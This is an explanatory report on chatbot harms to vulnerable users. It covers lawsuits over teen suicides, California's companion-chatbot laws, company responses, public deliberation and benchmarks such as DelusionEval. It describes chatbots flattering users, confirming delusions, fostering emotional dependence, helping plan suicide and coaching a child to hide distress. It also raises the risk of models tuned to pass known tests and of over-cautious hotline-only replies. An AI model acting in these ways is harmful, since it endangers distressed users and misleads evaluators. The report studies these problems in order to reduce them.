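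The parents allege that over several months the chatbot told Emma she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She once asked it how to stop being addicted to talking to it. The school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written, and her parents intervened in time. Google says its search AI connects people in crisis with real-world support.

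The suit is important partly because it invokes California's companion chatbot law, as Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports. Google can raise at least two objections. It may deny that a search engine is a companion, although the law applies to systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, however the company sells them. It may also argue that the law doesn't protect Emma, because she lives in North Carolina. The law defines an operator as someone who makes such a chatbot available to "a user in the state", which Google plainly does, but the court may have to decide whether the law also protects users who live elsewhere.

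| Case | What the family or user alleges | The company's position | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (2024) | Character.AI's design caused a 14-year-old's death | Settled on secret terms; Google denied any role in the design | Most claims could proceed; nothing on the facts |
| Raine (2025) | ChatGPT helped a 16-year-old plan his suicide | OpenAI denies responsibility | No finding on responsibility |
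| Seven suits (November 2025) | Four deaths and three breakdowns linked to ChatGPT | OpenAI contests liability | No finding on responsibility |
| Habib, Hill and Works (October 2026) | One death and two cases of psychosis | No admission | Nothing yet |
| Wan (October 2026) | ChatGPT planned a dangerous withdrawal from medication | OpenAI says newer models handle such cases better | Nothing yet |
| "Emma" (November 2026) | Google's search AI helped a 13-year-old plan her suicide | Google says its safeguards offer crisis support | Nothing yet |

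### How bereaved parents joined forces

Garcia told her story on a video call with other grieving parents, most of whom blamed social media for their children's deaths. One parent on the call was Julianna Arnold, whose 17-year-old daughter had died after meeting a man on Instagram. Cecilia Kang reports in *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* that Arnold and nine other families founded the group Parents Rise in early 2025. Parents who blamed chatbots soon sought out groups like hers.

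The older campaigners brought experience, much of it from failed efforts. They had sat in Senate hearings with photographs of their children and watched the Kids Online Safety Act pass the Senate by a wide margin and then fail in the House. They knew which offices to visit, and they knew that the states might act sooner than Congress.

In September 2025, Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, along with a mother whose son was in residential treatment after using Character.AI. The Federal Trade Commission had just opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots. In December, parents returned to Washington to oppose an attempt to block state AI laws, and projected "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the National Gallery of Art. They met the staff of the Senate majority leader, who wouldn't say whether he supported them.

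The parents had more success in the California legislature. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, spoke at a press conference with the sponsors of two chatbot bills in April 2026 and testified at a hearing, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). She attended with a photograph of her son when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of the bills on 10 September.

Moving testimony can also persuade people of more than the evidence supports. Jody Scheer, a retired paediatrician, supported a chatbot bill in Oregon by describing her grandson's compulsive use of an online game (Scheer, 2026). Games and chatbots may hold children's attention in similar ways, but a limit that works for one won't necessarily work for the other.

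The social media campaign has won more in court. *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, by Wilkins, reports that a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and Google had negligently harmed a child through addictive design. In August, Meta agreed to a proposed settlement of about $17 billion with the states and to limits on notifications and night-time use for minors. These results suggest that juries will accept a claim about addictive design, but they are less helpful to a family whose complaint is about what a chatbot wrote.

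### California's first law, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service.

| What the company must do | Whom the clause covers |
|---|---|
| Give notice that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person could be misled | Everyone |
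| Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services | Everyone |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Everyone |
| State that the user is talking to AI | Users the company knows are minors |
| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Users the company knows are minors |
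| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Users the company knows are minors |
| From July 2027, report its protocols and number of crisis referrals to the state each year | No individual users |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, for legal fees, and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum matters because it is hard to put a dollar amount on the harm from a missing notice.

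The notices would do little against a delusional spiral. James, who tried to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, knew it was an AI but believed it was alive, so a notice that it was artificial wouldn't have contradicted him. The break reminders also come too rarely to affect most users. A teenager who spent two hours a day on Character.AI, the average for its users, would never see a three-hour reminder.

The crisis protocol is the most useful clause, but it applies only once a conversation has turned to suicide or self-harm. The annual reports will show how many referrals companies made, but not whether anyone called the crisis line. A rise in referrals could mean that more people were in danger or that detection had improved.

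An earlier draft of SB 243 required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging people to use a chatbot more, according to LegiPlex, which compares versions of bills. Lawmakers dropped that clause, so the enacted law has almost nothing on dependence and nothing on flattery.

A rival bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, did address flattery. According to Government Technology, it would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including putting the child's beliefs above factual accuracy. Every chatbot does that occasionally, so the rule could have amounted to a ban on companion chatbots for children. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

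### Adam's Law

The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 returns to both problems. Companies that let children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks before they release or substantially change it, and must take "reasonable measures" to prevent certain behaviour. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) covers:

- excessive praise or flattery
- encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
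- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- simulating romantic interest, or claiming to be sentient
- asking for money to maintain the relationship.

These clauses match much of what researchers found in chat logs and on companion apps. The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change, including no push notifications and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, except for users aged 16 and over if the company has strong enough safeguards. Garcia had complained to the Senate about memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

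If a child appears to be in credible and imminent danger, the company must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The exception protects a child with an abusive parent. But a company can comply by providing only the crisis line, without telling any parent, which is less than Mathias Habib's mother is asking for.

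Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. They lose the $1,000 minimum that SB 243 gives them for breaches of duties to minors.

#### A gap of six months

Adam's Law replaces SB 243's duties to minors with stricter ones. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until 1 July. As the text stands, the old duties end in January, so for six months companies in California will have no duty to take measures against sexually explicit images or to remind children to take breaks. The general notice and the crisis protocol will still apply, and companies may keep the old safeguards anyway.

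Independent audits start even later, by January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That probably excludes most dedicated companion apps, so the first audits will mostly cover general-purpose chatbots from large companies. Character.AI, for example, is unlikely to reach the threshold, since its whole business is being sold for about $32 million.

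### Other states, Congress and China

New York's law came into force in November 2025, before California's. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. Unlike SB 243's break reminders, these notices go to adults too. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law doesn't address flattery or dependence.

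State legislatures passed more than two dozen child safety bills on social media and AI in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. One California bill bans toys with built-in companion chatbots until 2031. Congress has been slower. The GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors and require them to check every user's age. Adults would get reminders that the chatbot isn't human. In August 2026, Adam Raine's father was still complaining that the federal government was moving slowly.

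China's internet regulator went furthest with the draft rules on humanlike AI services it published in December 2025. Under the draft, companies may not design their services to make users dependent or to replace human contact. They must watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours, and let them leave easily. If someone threatens suicide, a human must take over the conversation. Much of this applies to adults.

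| Rule | Status | Disclosure and crisis response | Flattery and dependence | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Both | Neither | Covered |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Both | Break reminders for minors only | Disclosure and crisis response |
| Adam's Law | Signed September 2026; most duties start July 2027 | Both | Both | Only if the company applies the children's rules to everyone |
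| GUARD Act | Federal bill, introduced October 2025 | Disclosure, and penalties for encouraging suicide | Only by excluding minors | Disclosure and age checks |
| China's rules | Draft published December 2025 | Both | Mainly dependence | Covered |

The American rules mainly protect adults from mistaking a chatbot for a person or going without a referral in a crisis. Neither was the main problem for Brooks, who believed he had broken encryption, or for Wan, who was quietly changing her medication. Adults like them still depend on general negligence and defective-product law.

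They may also get some help from the attorneys general who wrote to chatbot companies in December 2025, because those officials described flattering and delusional replies as a danger to adults as well as children. Their letter doesn't bind the companies, but attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, as dozens of states did against Meta in 2023 before the proposed settlement.

California's statutes may also apply only within the state. Emma lives in North Carolina, and Mathias Habib's family is Lebanese. Both families could still bring ordinary claims for negligence and defective design in California, where the companies are based. A successful lawsuit could therefore protect more people than a stricter state law if companies responded by changing the product everywhere.

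### What companies changed

Character.AI has changed the most. After Garcia sued, it altered its models for minors, added disclaimers and began notifying users after an hour on the platform, according to Thubron in *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai*. It later launched a separate version for under-18s and a tool that gives parents some information about their children's use. In late October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Before then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day and lower the limit as the date approached.

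That was a gradual withdrawal with a known end date, which is roughly what adult users of GPT-4o might have wanted. Nobody seems to have published anything on how the teenagers fared afterwards. Some may have moved to other apps or given a false age.

One family's lawsuit suggests that how a child loses access to a companion app matters. A New York mother cut off her daughter's access to Character.AI after reading about Sewell Setzer in late 2024. The girl attempted suicide shortly afterwards, according to the family's complaint, which Hadas Gold describes in *More families sue Character.AI developer, alleging app played a role*. The family blames the chatbots for making her so attached. Even if they are right, the case is a reason to have other support in place before a child loses a companion.

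OpenAI announced parental controls shortly after the Raines sued, and on the day of the Senate hearing it promised a system to estimate users' ages. It also publicly supported Adam's Law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). In the week Emma's parents sued, Google said it would turn Gemini off by default for students. But NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* reports that schools that want Google Search must still accept AI features such as summaries.

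Lawsuits and hearings probably sped up these changes, given the timing. It is less clear that children are safer. Companies have mostly added controls, notices and age limits, which are easy to announce and to show to a court. It would be harder for outsiders to see whether chatbots flatter users less.

### The case against the rules

#### Speech

Adam's Law may end up in court. Google, Meta and TikTok have already sued to block another law Newsom signed that day, which bars addictive social media features for under-16s, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. If judges decide that a chatbot's output is speech, the clauses on flattery and emotional support will be the most vulnerable, because they regulate what the chatbot writes. Limits on notifications should be easier to defend because they concern how the product works. Families could therefore lose the clauses that most directly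 address the cause of the harm, leaving those that are easiest to get around.

#### Privacy

To treat children differently, a company has to find out which users are children. Adam's Law lets it rely on age signals from phones and app stores, or apply the children's rules to everyone. Under the second option, adults would face the two-hour limit until the company knew they weren't children. People who talk to a companion about their sexuality or their marriage have good reason not to attach proof of identity to their account.

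To detect danger, a system also has to read the conversations. Adam's Law requires companies to keep records that show a serious risk of self-harm, in some cases for at least three years. Those records could help a bereaved family find out what happened, but the company will also hold a teenager's most painful messages long after the crisis has passed, and may one day sell its business, as Character.AI is doing.

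#### Access to help

Many young people who turn to AI for their mental health say they have nobody else they trust. Adam's Law allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and bars them from discouraging a child from talking to an adult. But the penalties may make companies more cautious than the law requires. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million, so a lawyer might advise it to end any conversation about sadness by giving a hotline number.

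A lonely 15-year-old who isn't suicidal could then get a worse answer than before. The California Chamber of Commerce and others objected instead that the duties were overly prescriptive, and a startup group said the costs would fall hardest on small companies, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exemption from audits partly addresses the startups' concern, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether chatbots now refuse more often to talk to children who need it.

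The state could test this objection fairly cheaply. Before July 2027, researchers could send the main chatbots a few hundred messages written as if by teenagers, some in danger and others only sad or lonely, and repeat the test a year later. If the replies to teenagers in danger improved and the replies to the others didn't get worse, the objection would be much weaker.

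## Can the public shape how chatbots behave before harm is done?

Families usually go to court after a death or a breakdown, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot involved. The public can start to influence chatbots earlier in two other ways. In public deliberation, ordinary people discuss and vote on how AI should behave, and the organisers pass the results to developers. In public testing, outsiders decide what counts as a bad reply and check whether new models produce it.

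### How Global Dialogues works

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) holds a round of Global Dialogues about every two months. The company Prolific recruits the roughly 1,000 participants. According to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), an article on Prolific's own website, each region's share of the sample matches its share of the world's population. Southeast Asia, for example, has 8.5% of the world's people and supplies 8.5% of the participants. Where Prolific has plenty of volunteers, it also sets quotas by sex and country. Elsewhere it takes people from any country in the region, first come, first served. The sample matches the world by region, but everyone in it is online and willing to take part in internet studies.

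Participants spend about half an hour on Remesh, a platform for large group conversations. They write answers in their own words and vote on each other's answers, while the software translates between seven language groups. *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (2023) calls this "generative voting", because the participants supply both the votes and the statements they vote on. Unlike in an ordinary poll, participants can raise subjects the researcher never thought to ask about, such as saying goodbye to a retired AI companion.

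Nobody can read 1,000 answers in half an hour, so Remesh uses an algorithm to predict how the whole group would have voted on each one. If each person writes one answer and votes on 20 others, each answer gets about 20 votes. If 12 of those are favourable, true support could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. The rankings therefore depend a good deal on the algorithm, which is proprietary.

CIP says these sessions produce more considered opinions than a poll does. An earlier project that used similar dialogues to draft rules for AI assistants provides some evidence for this. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), support for a policy rose every time participants had evaluated its individual clauses. This could be because they understood the policy better, or because they had come to like something they had just spent time on.

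### What reaches developers

CIP publishes the data and lets companies, governments and charities add questions. In its earlier consultations, in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute agreed to be what CIP's *Global Dialogues* calls a "committed audience". They promised to take the results into account, though none promised to follow them.

CIP also uses people's answers to test models. Agnew, its research director, describes a test that has a model predict how people from a particular group would answer, then compares the prediction with their actual answers. This could show that a chatbot misrepresents the opinions of, say, older women in Kenya, but not whether it treats them well.

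Public input can also go directly into training. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a set of written principles. In an early experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and CIP ran in 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained one model on the principles they supported and another on the company's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on a standard test of social stereotypes and about as capable. The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles that a group of people voted for. But it wasn't about companionship, and both models were for research rather than for customers.

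### Tests that outsiders write

CIP's free platform Weval lets people without technical training write tests for chatbots. Each test has to specify what a good reply would do, which makes it more precise than a principle such as "don't encourage delusions" that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, a nurse could enter a message from a frightened patient and list what the reply should contain, such as a question about whether the patient is safe. Weval then sends the message to many models and scores their replies against the list.

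CIP worked with mental health professionals and the Human Line Project on a test covering suicide risk, child safety and symptoms of psychosis. CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its 2025 work, describes the test but gives no results. People who have been through a spiral may know warning signs that an engineer would miss. James, for example, hid his rescue of ChatGPT from everyone he knew, so he might want a chatbot to ask users whether they have told anyone about a project like his.

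#### Replaying real conversations

Harmed users had a smaller role in Stanford's *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, released August 2026). They supplied the conversations, but researchers decided what to look for. *DelusionEval* uses 589 passages, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusions and other psychological harm. The passages came from the same collection as the earlier Stanford study of delusional spirals.

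The researchers give a new model part of a real conversation, ending at one of the user's messages, and ask for the next reply. They repeat this at the user's next message, keeping the old chatbot's original reply in the conversation instead of the new model's. GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows a particular behaviour. There are 16 behaviours in five groups, and a model's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

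| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as confirming a delusion or claiming sentience | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or friendly attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

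The 71-percentage-point difference between the first and last columns is not a reliable measure of how far delusional behaviour has fallen. About half of the drop appears when the researchers rerun GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. They had picked passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a rerun would probably look better even if the model hadn't changed. The rerun also lacked the app's memory and standing instructions, and it used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

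The fair comparison is between GPT-4o's second attempt and GPT-5.4, because both models faced the same passages under the same conditions. Delusional behaviour fell from 50.3% to 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. GPT-5.4 did better no matter which one of the 18 participants the researchers left out.

The remaining 15.6% covers four behaviours and is also milder than it sounds, because about two-thirds of it comes from metaphysical talk. GPT-5.4 confirmed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies to the relevant passages, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o.

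#### What 350 more messages do

The passages are short so that the researchers could remove personal details by hand. In separate tests of GPT-5.4, they added earlier messages from the same conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. (Failing to discourage self-harm is different from encouraging it, which GPT-5.4 never did in the main test.)

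This result is less certain than the comparison with GPT-4o. The self-harm passages came from only six people. The second figure also leaves out conversations with fewer than 350 earlier messages, so the two figures cover partly different conversations. But a broader analysis, which allowed for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation, found that replies discouraging harm became about four points less common with each 100 extra messages. That would be 14 points over 350 messages, roughly in line with the 11-point change. A short test probably makes GPT-5.4 look safer than it would be late in a long conversation.

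### Are newer models better?

On the whole they are, but it depends on the company. Moore and colleagues tested models from five developers and found no steady improvement with size or release date.

| Model | Confirmed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 20.6% |
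| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

Google's newer Flash-Lite confirmed delusions more often than its predecessor but was better at discouraging self-harm. The small Qwen model confirmed few delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a model that rarely behaves badly may still fail to help users. Moore and colleagues warn that a model can do well on their test without being clinically safe.

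Other studies also find large differences between companies. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, invented a user called Lee, who gradually comes to believe that the world is a simulation. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* reports that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier than GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5. A long conversation history made some models worse but others safer, perhaps because it gave them more evidence that Lee was unwell.

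Attachment may be harder to fix than delusions. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a model play four adults who begin with ordinary requests, such as help with homework, and then grow attached to the chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. Six of eight models encouraged the relationship significantly more when the characters treated the chatbot as a person, declared affection and relied on it for decisions than when the same characters stayed detached. Models from the same company behaved similarly, which suggests that company-wide training choices matter more than a model's size.

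That count of six comes from one of two AI judges. The judges ranked the eight models in the same order, but they reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, mostly because they used the low end of the scale differently. DelusionEval relies on one judge, so its big gaps between models are more trustworthy than its small ones. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that the same model can behave very differently in the ChatGPT app and through the developer interface that automated tests use. But in the app too, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

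#### Tests since the spring

Companies have released stronger models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, but DelusionEval has no published scores for them yet. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce reported on dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious.

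Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, ran a small test in November, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5. The chatbot correctly criticised a delusional claim shown to it in isolation, but affirmed the same claim in conversation. When instructed to be honest, it pushed back, then returned to agreeing within a few turns. Luthra suspects that its own earlier replies cause this, which would fit the flywheel that Mehta and colleagues described, but he hasn't tested it. If he is right, teaching models more about delusions won't help much, and developers should instead train them to maintain a correction.

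### Has public input changed a chatbot?

The public has influenced a chatbot's principles in at least one case. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from Collective Constitutional AI, which used a public vote. But this is only one principle, and it has little to do with companionship or delusions.

In August 2025, OpenAI came close to letting the public shape how its chatbots behave before harm is done. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of several prompts and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with a model's reading of the Spec about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic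 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then adopted some changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest.

This changed the written rules, but OpenAI didn't report whether any model behaved differently as a result, or ask participants whether the final changes reflected what they had meant. Another weakness for questions about companions is that rankings made on the spot, like the ratings used in training, capture only what people like in the short term. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance. Participants' written reasons helped somewhat, because a researcher who read them inferred that people wanted the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that an automated analysis had missed.

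CIP says in its review that Weval's tests affected "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, but it doesn't name any models or decisions, so outsiders can't check the claim. Most of the traceable changes in chatbot behavior had other causes.

| Change | What came before it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic adds a principle on disability rights (2024) | A public vote on principles |
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Users' complaints and the company's own monitoring |
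| OpenAI edits its Model Spec (2025) | Rankings by about 1,000 people |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors (November 2025) | Lawsuits by families |
| OpenAI offers more warmth in newer models (by January 2026) | Protests by users who wanted GPT-4o back |

The order of events doesn't prove what caused each change, but OpenAI credited users' feedback for the last one. So the clearest public influence on how a companion behaves came from a protest that pushed towards more warmth, which many bereaved families would oppose.

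The large fall in delusional replies between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had improved ChatGPT's handling of psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance with advice from more than 170 clinicians. By then the company also faced the Raines' lawsuit and months of news stories about delusions. Expert advice, legal risk and bad publicity probably all contributed, but nothing published connects the improvement to a public deliberation.

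### A voice without power

This would not surprise critics of such projects. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, quotes the planner Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about city planning in 1969 and called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Arnstein complained that officials could claim to have heard everyone and then do as they liked.

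Bondre lists ways this happens with AI. Developers ask for opinions after making the main decisions, let people choose only between options the developers have picked, and don't let people answer "don't build this". Much of this applies to OpenAI's exercise. The company chose the prompts, supplied the replies and decided which proposals to accept. It didn't ask participants whether ChatGPT should express affection at all, or how much notice people should get before it retires a model. OpenAI did publish the data and describe most of these limits itself. That makes the exercise more useful, but it doesn't give the participants more control.

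Published tests give the public some influence, because outsiders can run them without the company's consent. Running DelusionEval once on one model cost between about $34 and $228, which a newspaper or a parents' group could afford. A bad score can embarrass a company, and a competitor's good score may put more pressure on it. Nicholls told Futurism that reinforcing delusions is "a preventable alignment failure". If one chatbot rarely confirms delusions, a family suing the maker of another can argue that a safer design was available, which matters in a claim of defective design whether or not the company is willing to listen.

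Published scores could plausibly push companies to fix their companions, but there is no documented case of this yet. People in a delusional spiral don't check rankings before they open an app. Companies can also train a model to pass a known test without making it much safer elsewhere, so testers need to keep some test conversations secret. The testers also aren't fully independent. CIP's funders include Google's charity, its partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google supported the work on DelusionEval.

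Companies could give the public more power by making promises in advance. Before a public deliberation, a company could promise to respond to every proposal that wins broad support and to publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. It could also promise not to release a model that confirms users' delusions more often than the one it replaces. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, so it would only have to let outsiders choose the test and see the result.

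### Whose voice counts?

A representative sample is a poor way to find people with rare experiences, because it gives everyone an equal chance of being selected. If chatbots seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues for starting with those most likely to be harmed, since the opinions of people with little at stake can dilute theirs. Her example is a set of forums run by Meta and Stanford, which asked thousands of people whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots. Most of the participants presumably had no such relationship themselves.

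But choosing the most affected people doesn't settle the matter, because a mother whose son died and a woman whose companion helps her get through the week both have a great deal at stake. Organisers can largely determine the answer by choosing whom to invite. Polgar and Ferentinos' *AI Companions* reports an informal survey of 108 people, mostly professionals interested in responsible technology, of whom only 19.8% thought companions could reduce loneliness. A survey of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI members would presumably find the opposite.

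Tests involve the same choice, though less visibly. DelusionEval counts romantic interest and friendly affection among its delusion-linked behaviours because they were common in the harmed users' logs, but many people with an AI partner have one for exactly those things. It even counts praise as a sign of sycophancy. One reply earned the maximum score for congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety, which most families would be glad to see. A company that tried to bring all these scores to zero would stop its chatbot from comforting users as well as from confirming their delusions.

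Companion users and bereaved families may disagree less than their campaigns suggest. Few companion users want a chatbot to tell a suicidal person to hide their thoughts from their family, and many of the families' demands concern children. A deliberation could look for common ground by inviting equal numbers from both groups and ranking each proposal by its support in the group that likes it less. Suppose 90% of companion users and 30% of bereaved relatives back one proposal, while 60% of each group backs another. Both average 60% support, but the second ranks higher because its lowest support is 60% rather than 30%. CIP already uses similar methods to find agreement across groups.

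Some disagreements would remain, such as whether a chatbot should tell an adult that it loves her. It would be reasonable to give the groups different weight on different questions. Harmed users, relatives and clinicians know most about what a chatbot should do when someone is suicidal or losing touch with reality, and a company shouldn't remove those protections because a majority of contented users vote against them. People who have companions should have more say over how affectionate one may be with an adult who understands what it is, because a ban would affect them most. Parents and the wider public have a stronger claim to decide the defaults for children. The hardest cases are adults who seem content but are gradually becoming dependent, since they are both contented and harmed users and may not know it. People who have recovered from dependence could speak for them, provided the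 organisers also invite some who kept their companions and did well.
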